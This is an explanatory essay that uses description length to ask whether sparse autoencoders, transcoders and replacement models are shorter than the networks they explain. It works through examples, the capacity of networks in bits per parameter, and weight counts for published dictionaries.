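# Description length as a test of whether neural network decompositions explain anything

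## What does it mean to measure an explanation in bits?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most of its methods are decompositions, which rewrite the network, or the numbers it produces along the way, as a large collection of smaller parts, in the hope that people can study the parts one at a time. The rewritten account may not be simpler, since a million simple parts may be harder to understand than one complicated machine. Information theory offers a way to compare the complexity of the decomposition and the original in bits. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to transmit it under a stated code, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model that gives the shortest total description of the data.

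### Networks and their rewritings

A neural network applies a long series of arithmetic operations to a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of fixed numbers, adds some constants, and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate lists, called activations, change with the input. A language model works on text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which successive layers read and add to. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for tests, this list has 768 entries. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each token separately.

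The obvious parts to study would be the single entries of these lists, the neurons. Unfortunately one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so smear each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the smearing. It is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many. In the standard form given by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

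$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here x has d entries and z has n, usually with n much larger than d. Each column of the decoder matrix is a learned direction called a latent. A feature is a concept the network is supposed to represent, which a latent may or may not capture. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero. The average number of non-zero entries per token is called L0. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

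An autoencoder describes the state of the network at one place. A transcoder describes a step. It reads the input of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output, so that, as *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* puts it, a wider and sparsely activating layer stands in for a densely activating one. The equations are much the same, except that the target is the MLP's output y and no longer x itself. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, goes further and lets each latent write to its own layer and every later one:

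$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold above zero. The sum combines what layers up to ℓ contribute to the approximation of MLP ℓ.

A replacement model is the original network with some layers swapped for sparse, more readable substitutes. Ameisen and colleagues built one in which a transcoder replaces all the MLPs and the attention layers stay the same. For an 18-layer language model, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded easy prompts and those the original predicted incorrectly. To study a single prompt, they use a local replacement model, which keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original network's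 run on that prompt and adds back the error term, the difference between what the network computed and what the transcoder reconstructs. Its outputs therefore match the original's exactly by construction, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that this match does not guarantee the same mechanisms.

### Ten points and a curve

A code assigns each possible message its own string of zeros and ones. The simplest codes use strings of equal length, so picking out one of M possible messages takes log₂ M bits. A whole number between 0 and 1,023, for example, takes 10 bits. If some messages are more frequent than others, a better code gives the frequent ones shorter strings. The ideal length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits. The average of this length over all messages is the entropy, which is the lowest average length any code can reach without losing information.

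In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses three sequences of 10,000 binary digits to show how much compressibility can vary. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and a code fixed beforehand has less than a one in a million chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits. The third falls between these two. It has about four 0s for every 1, which gives it an entropy of 0.72 bits per digit, so about 7,200 bits are enough to encode it.

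An explanation can be measured in bits when a sender has to transmit it along with the data. Suppose a sender wants to transmit ten measurements, taken at x = 0, 1, ..., 9, to a receiver who already has the x-values. The measurements (invented, like the code below, for illustration) are 102, 138, 185, 232, 272, 325, 375, 431, 482 and 542. The sender could list them at 10 bits each, or send a curve and then the corrections that turn the curve's predictions into the data. The second method is a two-part code, which sends a model first and then the data given the model. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis H plus the bits for the data D once the receiver has H.

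Suppose each coefficient is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which takes 10 bits. The ten corrections all use the same number of bits, just enough for the largest of them. An 8-bit header gives the number of coefficients and the number of bits per correction. The total number of bits is then as follows.

| What the sender transmits | Opening bits | Curve | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
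| Plain list | 8 | 0 | 100 | 108 |
| Straight line | 8 | 20 | 50 | 78 |
| Second-degree curve | 8 | 30 | 30 | 68 |
| Third-degree curve | 8 | 40 | 30 | 78 |
| Ninth-degree curve | 8 | 100 | 0 | 108 |

The line 90 + 49x misses by as much as 14, so each correction takes 5 bits. The curve 100 + 40x + x² never misses by more than 4, so each correction takes 3 bits. A third-degree curve needs another coefficient and cannot reduce the misses enough to save even one bit per point. The ninth-degree curve passes through every point but saves nothing, because it only moves the data into the coefficients. (An exact fit would in fact need more than the ten bits per coefficient allowed here.) Grünwald uses polynomial fitting in the same way to show why description length guards against overfitting. A better fit requires a longer model, and past some point the model grows by more bits than the better fit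 saves.

The bits used to specify the coefficients also count toward the total. If the sender uses only 5 bits for each coefficient of the second-degree curve, the coefficients must be multiples of 32 and the x² term vanishes. That shortens the description of the curve by 15 bits, but the corrections grow to 8 bits each and the total rises to 103. With 20 bits per coefficient the total is 98, because the extra digits cannot remove the scatter. The right precision depends on how much data there is to explain. In Grünwald's account, a parameter fitted to n observations should get roughly ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million observations.

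The minimum description length principle goes back to Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), which proposed choosing both the number of parameters and their values by minimising the length of the description of the observed data. Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method ten years earlier. Grünwald's 2007 textbook became the major reference, according to the survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020). *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) covers developments since the textbook.

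The weakness of the two-part code is L(H). The natural code for the data has length −log₂ P(D|H), but hypotheses have no natural code. The same curve may take many bits under one code and few under another, and anyone who has already seen the data can devise a code that describes them in a single bit. The code therefore has to be chosen before the data are seen. Using the shortest computer program that prints the data (its length is their Kolmogorov complexity) doesn't solve the problem in practice, because no algorithm can find that program in every case.

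Models with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. Grünwald cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws from psychophysics, each with two free parameters. They generated samples of four points from one law and fitted both laws to each sample. The wrong law fitted better in 67% of the trials because it can fit more patterns. Later versions of MDL penalize this flexibility directly.

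### Codes that lose something

So far the receiver has recovered the ten numbers exactly, which makes the code lossless, and MDL as Grünwald presents it allows only lossless codes. A lossy code gives up some of the detail. If the sender leaves out the corrections, the second-degree curve takes 38 bits and gives every measurement to within 4. The straight line takes 28 bits and gives every measurement to within 14. A single constant, 322, takes 18 bits and gives every measurement to within 220. The second-degree curve gave the shortest lossless code, but with lossy codes each of the three is the shortest at some tolerance, so we can't say which explanation is shortest until someone fixes the tolerance.

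Sparse autoencoders are lossy, so in practice x̂ never quite equals x. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) therefore treat an autoencoder as a message to a friend who will accept a stated amount of error, either in the activations themselves or in the quality of the network's predictions. The message is a two-part code consisting of the latent activations for each input and the decoder, which the friend needs only once. Among autoencoders within the tolerance, they prefer the one with the shortest message, whereas the usual practice is to prefer the one with the fewest active latents.

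The description length has to include the decoder, because otherwise a trivial solution wins. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with only one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a latent for every possible activation vector, and would be of no interest. Like the ninth-degree curve, it stores the data in the model itself. Its L0 would be 1, the lowest possible for any dictionary in use, so anyone who looked only at sparsity and error would have to call it the best explanation.

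### Activations, weights and computation

In the curve example, the message described ten numbers, but a message about a network could describe more than one thing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that sparse dictionaries are meant to give short descriptions of the activations on each input, by stating which latents are active and how strongly. Their own method, a parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, few of which are necessary on any input. It is meant to give short descriptions of the weights in use. Their ultimate goal is a short description of the computation, the nonlinear steps that lead from input to output, and they call the description length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for that. The description length of the activations must also be a proxy, since activations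 are the results of the computation.

A made-up neuron shows how a short description can fail to explain a computation. The neuron has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and its output is max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. One bit is enough to describe its activation on any given input, but that bit contains no information about the rule. The neuron's parameters are two weights of 1 and a constant of −1. When a and b are both 1, we can keep only the weight on a, set the other two parameters to zero, and still get an output of 1. No shorter list of parameters gives the right output, but this one is a false account of the neuron, because the neuron computes whether a and b are both 1 and the list leaves out b.

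Bushnaq and colleagues guard against such cases by requiring the output to survive the removal of the supposedly unnecessary parts in any combination, not just all together. Removing only the constant gives an output of 2, and removing only the weight on b gives 0, so all three parameters now count as necessary. This answer is better, but it is still a list of numbers, and the reader has to work out that they amount to "both". For larger pieces of a network, this last step is most of the work. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they have no principled general measure of how simple the computation in a piece of the weights is.

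Researchers often present their findings as an attribution graph, which records how strongly each part of the network influenced each later part on a particular prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues observe of their own graphs that one cannot calculate the network's output from them without going back to the network. This is because the graph leaves out the function that connects each pair of parts.

A short description can also get the computation wrong while getting the behaviour right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a Boolean toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour, and the usual sparsity penalties could favour this rewriting. The paper describes its evidence that this happens in real language models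 as preliminary, but the toy case shows that sparsity and matching outputs together don't guarantee a faithful account.

Interpretability differs from classical MDL because the researcher has a true state of nature to match, namely the network, which is stored on a disk and can be run with parts removed to see what happens. In Rissanen's philosophy, as Grünwald reports it, there is no true state of nature, only models and data, and a model succeeds if it compresses the data. Preferring short models is then a strategy for drawing inferences and doesn't imply that simple models are more likely to be true. An account that compresses a network's outputs may therefore be good statistics but still fail as reverse engineering because it misdescribes how the network works.

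A number of bits has meaning only relative to what the receiver already has. The receiver of the ten measurements already had the x-values and the format of the message, so the message did not have to include them. Likewise, someone who has the original network and can look up its attention patterns and errors needs a much shorter message than someone who must do without it. If the receiver is a person, the message must be understandable as well as short. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. A person must be able to understand each latent by itself and then add up the results, because a dictionary of any substantial size has far too many possible interactions to keep in mind. So a claim that a decomposition is simpler than the network it came from must specify which object the short description describes, for which reader, and at what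 accuracy.

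## How many bits does the network itself hold?

To say that an explanation is shorter than a network, we first need the network's length, which can be measured in several ways. Raw storage is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. Compressed size is the number of bits left after rounding or deleting as many weights as possible while keeping the loss below a stated limit. (A language model's loss is its average −log P for the token that comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions.) Learned information is the amount of information that training has put into the weights, which researchers estimate by making networks memorise data of known size. The prequential code length is the number of bits needed to send the training data to a receiver who trains an identical network along the way. For GPT-2 small, these figures range from about 100 million to 4 billion bits, so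 the choice of measure can decide whether an explanation counts as shorter.

### Paying for precision

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take 3.97 billion bits, or 496 megabytes. Sending this file is one way to describe the network, so its size is an upper limit on the network's description length, but that size depends on the file format. The same network at 16 bits per weight takes half the space and behaves almost identically, so many of the stored digits, like the extra digits in the curve's coefficients, explain nothing about its behavior.

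The practice of measuring a network's weights in bits goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender sends the outputs in a two-part code, with the weights of a trained network in place of the curve's coefficients. Hinton and van Camp argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

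Sending every weight to the same fine precision is, in their words, "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can be quite imprecise without affecting the predictions. They therefore replaced each weight with a bell curve, whose mean μ is the weight's value and whose spread σ is its permitted imprecision. If sender and receiver agree beforehand on a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, the cost of one weight in bits is

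$$\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1}{2\ln 2}$$

By this formula, a weight with mean 0.5 takes 6.1 bits at a spread of 0.01, 2.8 bits at a spread of 0.1, and 0.6 bits at a spread of 0.5. These figures are low because they leave out the random bits the sender uses to pick one exact value from the bell curve. The sender transmits that value in full. Once the receiver has all the correct outputs, he can rerun the same training, recover the bell curve, and work out which random bits the sender used. Hinton and van Camp subtract those bits because the receiver gets them as well.

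The usual way to reduce precision today is quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values (256 of them for 8-bit weights). Pruning deletes weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, collected published results for MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. A network with 98.4% accuracy took 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and about 400,000 bits after compression, with the same accuracy.

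How coarsely a network's weights can be rounded depends on how redundant they are. If a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so a code for this network only has to specify the product. Classical MDL assumes that different parameters always give different models, which is false for neural networks. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, covers models with this kind of redundancy. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. The fraction of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. A model with two parameters and no redundancy has λ = 1, which gives about 10 bits when ε is 0.001. If one of the two parameters has no effect, λ is ½ and about 5 bits are enough.

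Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this theory to extend MDL to neural networks. They proved that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by only about λ log n after n observations. Without redundancy, λ is d/2 for d parameters, which gives Grünwald's ½ log n per parameter. Redundancy makes λ smaller. Their proof assumes that the network can match the source of the data exactly, which is doubtful for human text, so they also ran experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many stages of training. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated λ around the current weights and found the coarsest rounding of those weights that raised the loss by at most 0.5. The models became harder to compress as they learned, and over a long stretch of training the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² =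 0.98).

A rise of 0.5 is a generous allowance. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual for language models, the rounded model gives the correct token about 40% less probability on geometric average. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results at other limits, but they warn that estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values. So the experiment is good evidence that compressibility tracks what a network has learned, but it doesn't provide a reliable bit count for any particular network.

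### Sending a network without its weights

The compressed MNIST network takes 400,000 bits to send. A plain list of the 60,000 labels takes 60,000 × log₂ 10, or 199,000 bits, which is about half as many. Blier and Ollivier avoided this problem with the prequential code, which builds on 1984 work by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Both have the images, but only Alice has the labels.
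2. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K classes.
3. Both train the network on these labels and arrive at identical weights.
4. Alice sends the next block of labels, using the network's predictions as the code. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far and go back to step 4, until there are no labels left.

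If the first block has t₁ labels and θₛ stands for the weights after s blocks, the total is

$$L_{\mathrm{preq}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_s}(\text{labels of block } s+1 \mid \text{images})$$

At the end, Bob has every label and can train the same final network as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, a plain list of the labels takes 166,000 bits. The weights of a good network take about 428 million bits at full precision, and about 14 million with the best published compression that Blier and Ollivier cite. Their prequential code took 45,300 bits for the labels and the network together, and the network reached 93.3% accuracy on new images. A modern version of Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight method took 89,000 bits and produced a less accurate network.

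To find the network's share of the message, we subtract the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final network from the start. In an invented example, Alice sends 4,000 yes-or-no labels in four equal blocks, at an average of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label, so the message takes 2,300 bits. If the final network encodes all 4,000 labels at an average of 0.25 bits each, they take 1,000 bits. The other 1,300 bits are needed because Bob starts without the network. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the weights contain about the data.

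Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this interpretation was only heuristic, because the message encodes only labels, not weights. They proved that the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the training procedure. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels almost perfectly. A language model trained on a large body of text never does, because the next word is often impossible to predict, so the interpretation remains heuristic for language models. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the same quantity, which on a graph is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They call it a simple heuristic and prefer a more rigorous estimate that compares a teacher model with a student.

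Slow learning also makes the prequential code longer. In Blier and Ollivier's best run on CIFAR-10, the network's predictions encoded new labels in fewer bits than a plain list after 1,000 images, but the early predictions had been so poor that the total message only became shorter than the list after 5,000. Two training runs that ended at the same weights could therefore get different lengths, so the prequential length is best treated as an upper bound on the number of bits in the network itself.

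### Filling networks with random facts

Memorisation experiments measure how much information fits into the weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors, employers and pronouns. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. They turned these facts into English biographies and used them to train GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch. Because the facts were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits it had stored from its loss on the words that stated those facts.

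When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models that stored the most for their size held 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, the maximum was about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely reduced the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

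In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation as the total information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions. This amount grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since better training might store more.

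*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels on another family of transformers, which held only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number evidently depends on the architecture, the task and the training, so we can't apply it to a new network with much confidence.

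Capacity is also different from content. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then lost some of that detail as they learned general patterns. Morris and colleagues also mention that other researchers have rounded language models to less than 2 bits per parameter and kept much of their usefulness. That would be impossible if the useful content took up 3.6 bits per parameter.

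### Four figures for GPT-2 small

The table applies these measures to GPT-2 small. Every total is a calculation for 124 million parameters, not a measurement of the released model. The 8-bit row assumes that the released weights tolerate rounding as well as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did. The capacity rows assume that the network is filled to capacity. None of these works gives a training curve for GPT-2 small, so the prequential row is an illustration. It assumes 10 billion tokens of training text, each seen once, and an average loss 0.1 bits per token above the final value.

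| Measure | Bits per parameter | Total (millions of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage, 32-bit | 32 | 3,968 |
| Raw storage, 16-bit | 16 | 1,984 |
| Prequential excess (assumed curve) | 8.1 | 1,000 |
| Quantised to 8-bit | 8 | 992 |
| Capacity for random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 446 |
| Capacity for facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 248 |
| Capacity for random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 99 |

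The parameter count depends on which weights are included. Allen-Zhu and Li count only 88 million for GPT-2 small, because their biographies use 3,275 of its roughly 50,000 tokens and they leave out the weights for the rest. Using their count would reduce the 248 million bits to 176 million. The prequential figure is the least stable. With the same average excess over 300 billion tokens, it would be 30 billion bits, which is more than seven times the raw storage and therefore useless as an upper bound.

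The 8-bit figure is the most practical ceiling for judging a decomposition, provided that rounding to 8 bits does as little harm as assumed in the table. A description of GPT-2 small that takes much more than a billion bits is longer than a file anyone could make by rounding the weights.

### The floor under a complete explanation

Suppose a network has learned the biographies of a million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Each person takes 47.6 bits for the facts and about 7 for the name, so the whole set takes about 55 million bits. A complete explanation must let a reader work out the network's answers about each person. A description of fewer than 55 million bits can't do this for every possible set of biographies, because there are more sets than descriptions that short. Allen-Zhu and Li use a more careful version of this counting argument to set a lower bound on the network's size.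 The same argument applies to any complete account of the network, whether it consists of latents, pieces of the weights or plain English.

If GPT-2 small were full of such facts at 2 bits per parameter, the floor would be 248 million bits, or about 10,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character. The real floor may be much lower, because web text is an inefficient way to teach facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was biographies too numerous to learn, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored up to 20 times fewer of the useful facts at 100 presentations each. At that rate, about 0.05 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small would hold 6 million bits of facts, or about 260 pages.

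The floor applies to readers who don't already have the facts and can't get them by retraining the network. For a receiver who has the training text and the training program, the shortest description of the network may be the recipe for training it, because rebuilding the weights takes little more than a random seed. Finzi and colleagues discuss an extreme case, AlphaZero, a game-playing system trained without human games. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short, so classical information theory implies that its large networks contain almost no information. Finzi and colleagues reject this conclusion and measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Explanations should be held to the same standard, because a person who follows the recipe ends up with the same unreadable weights.

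A complete explanation can still organise the facts better than the network does. For the million biographies, it could be a table of people and a short account of how the network finds a name and returns the attribute. The table would take at least 55 million bits, but anyone could read it and check an entry, and the account of the lookup would cover every row. The network is less orderly. Allen-Zhu and Li mention, without giving figures, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, and they compare the arrangement to a safe with combination locks. Separating the facts from the machinery would therefore improve our understanding even if it saved few bits. An account of a single behaviour could leave out most of the table.

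## Are sparse dictionaries and replacement models larger than the networks they explain?

Sparse dictionaries and replacement models are usually larger than the networks they explain, often by a factor of ten or more. A set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents at each of the 12 layers has about 461 million weights, while the network has 124 million. At 8 bits per weight, the autoencoders take 3.7 billion bits, well above the practical upper limit of about a billion bits for the network. Counting weights measures description length only crudely, because many of a dictionary's weights may be unused, repetitive or easy to compress. But the count requires only a few published numbers, and we can use it to work out how much a dictionary would have to be compressed before it could be the shorter description.

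### Counting the weights

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has d weights in the encoder and d in the decoder, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream, so D latents need 2Dd weights. With 25,000 latents and a residual stream of 768 entries, that is 38.4 million weights per layer, and the biases add less than 0.1%.

A layer of GPT-2 with width d has about 12d² weights, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP. An autoencoder with D latents has more weights than the layer once D is greater than 6d, or 4,608 for GPT-2 small. Most dictionaries in use are far wider than that. An autoencoder also doesn't replace any part of the network, so its weights add to the original ones.

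A transcoder replaces an MLP. The MLP in GPT-2 has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, so it has the same form as a transcoder with 4d latents. A transcoder with 32d latents is an MLP eight times as wide, with eight times as many weights. Many newer networks use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, so the ratio of transcoder weights to MLP weights is about a third lower.

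Cross-layer transcoders are larger because each latent needs a separate decoder list for every layer it writes to. In a three-layer network, a latent in the first layer writes to three layers, one in the second to two, and one in the third only to its own. The average is two. In a network with L layers the average is (L + 1)/2, and each latent also needs one encoder list, so F latents spread evenly over the layers need

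$$N_{\mathrm{CLT}} = F\,d\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

weights. If every layer gets the same number of latents, F grows with L as well, and doubling the depth almost quadruples the total. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on a large set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind, list this growth among their main engineering problems. With 24,576 latents at each layer of GPT-2 small, separate transcoders need 453 million weights and a cross-layer transcoder needs 1.7 billion.

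The formula can be checked against Ameisen and colleagues' estimates of training compute. They estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train on a billion tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per weight per token, so their estimate implies 63 billion weights, while the formula gives 67 billion. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, their estimate implies 383 billion weights and the formula gives 403 billion.

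### From one to twenty-six times the network

The table applies the formulas to several networks. The GPT-2 small rows with 25,000 and 24,576 latents are nearly the same width, so comparing them shows how many weights are added by writing to later layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained the cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in *CLT-Forge*, which describes an open software library. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the one for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. For the Gemma 2 2B row, Ameisen and colleagues only estimated the resources a training run would need. All the weight totals are calculations that leave out constants and assume residual streams of 768 entries for GPT-2 small, 1,152 for Gemma 3 1B, 2,048 for Llama, 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 for Qwen. Widths such as 16k stand for powers of two (16,384).

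| Network (billions of weights) | Dictionary | Total latents | Billions of weights | Multiple of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (0.124) | SAE, 25,000 per layer | 300,000 | 0.46 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 small (0.124) | Cross-layer transcoder, 24,576 per layer | 295,000 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1.0) | SAE, 16k per layer | 426,000 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1.0) | SAE, 256k per layer | 6.8 million | 15.7 | 16 |
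| Gemma 3 1B (1.0) | Cross-layer transcoder, 512k in total | 524,000 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (1.24) | Cross-layer transcoder, 65,536 per layer | 1.05 million | 20.4 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2.6) | Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million in total | 2 million | 67 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B (8.2) | Cross-layer transcoder, 32,768 per layer | 1.18 million | 94 | 11 |

McDougall and colleagues don't specify in their list of models whether 512k is the number of latents in each layer or in all 26 together. The 512k row is based on the second reading, which is probably correct. They built their multi-layer dictionaries by selecting latents from single-layer ones, and the widest single-layer transcoders they list have 256k latents, so a layer could hardly have started with 512k. If each layer did have 512k latents, the transcoder would have 228 billion weights.

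For tracing circuits, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests transcoders with 16k latents per layer, the choice with the smallest ratio in the table, because wider ones can require a very large amount of computation. A single-layer transcoder has as many weights as an autoencoder of the same width, so a set covering every layer of Gemma 3 1B is about as large as the model itself.

The last column understates the relative size of transcoders, because they replace only the MLPs. The MLPs of GPT-2 small have 57 million weights, so the cross-layer transcoder, with 1.7 billion, is 30 times as large as the part it replaces. Transcoders also reproduce the MLPs only approximately. The one for Qwen3-8B has 94 billion weights and still leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

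The cross-layer transcoders with the most latents in these works are still the ones Anthropic trained in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with a total of 10 million latents across all layers for their 18-layer research model, and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoder has 17 layers and each latent needs ten lists of weights on average. That comes to 100 billion weights for every thousand entries in the residual stream. The formula can't give a figure for the larger transcoder because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's depth and width.

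### Why the totals for whole suites are misleading

Much larger numbers than these appear in announcements. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million latents in total. Counting versions with different sparsity, the release included over 2,000 autoencoders with hundreds of billions of weights, and training them took over a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor for the Gemma 3 models, gives a total of more than 1 trillion trained parameters. That is dozens of times the 27 billion parameters of the largest Gemma 3 model, but the total covers several models, so the ratio doesn't show how many parameters it takes to explain one network.

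But most of the dictionaries in a suite are alternatives to one another. Lieberum and colleagues provide autoencoders of seven widths for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from 16k to 1 million latents. Together, the seven widths have 2.1 million latents. Someone could describe the residual stream at every layer with just the narrowest autoencoder for each of the 26 layers. These have 426,000 latents in total, or 1.4% of the 30 million, and about 2 billion weights, fewer than the network's 2.6 billion.

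The files on disk contain the same kind of repetition. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att*, which holds the autoencoders for the attention outputs of Gemma 2 2B, takes 175 gigabytes, while the network takes about 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. In the matching download of transcoders, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, the folder for one layer at the 16k width takes 1.51 gigabytes. A single transcoder of that width takes 0.3 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, so the folder evidently holds about five versions of it.

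Gemma Scope 2 offers even more options. Each layer has 12 autoencoders, covering three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), two widths and two levels of sparsity. It also has eight transcoders, in the same widths and sparsities, with and without an added linear path from the MLP's input to its output. Each of these 20 dictionaries comes in a base-model and a chat-model version. For Gemma 3 1B, they have about 334 billion weights in total across all layers, if every site is as wide as the residual stream. A set with just one 16k autoencoder per layer has less than 1 billion in total.

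This total for a single network suggests that "over 1 trillion" is a very loose lower bound, because Gemma 3 1B is the second smallest of the five sizes and the larger models need larger dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues also trained wider dictionaries at four selected layers, multi-layer dictionaries, and repeats with different random seeds so that researchers can check which results depend on chance.

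Even a single dictionary can be larger than the whole network, however. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, documents the widest autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on its page *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M*. The autoencoder has 1,048,576 latents, so it needs 4.8 billion weights to describe the activations at one place in a network that has 2.6 billion weights in total.

### How many weights are in use at once

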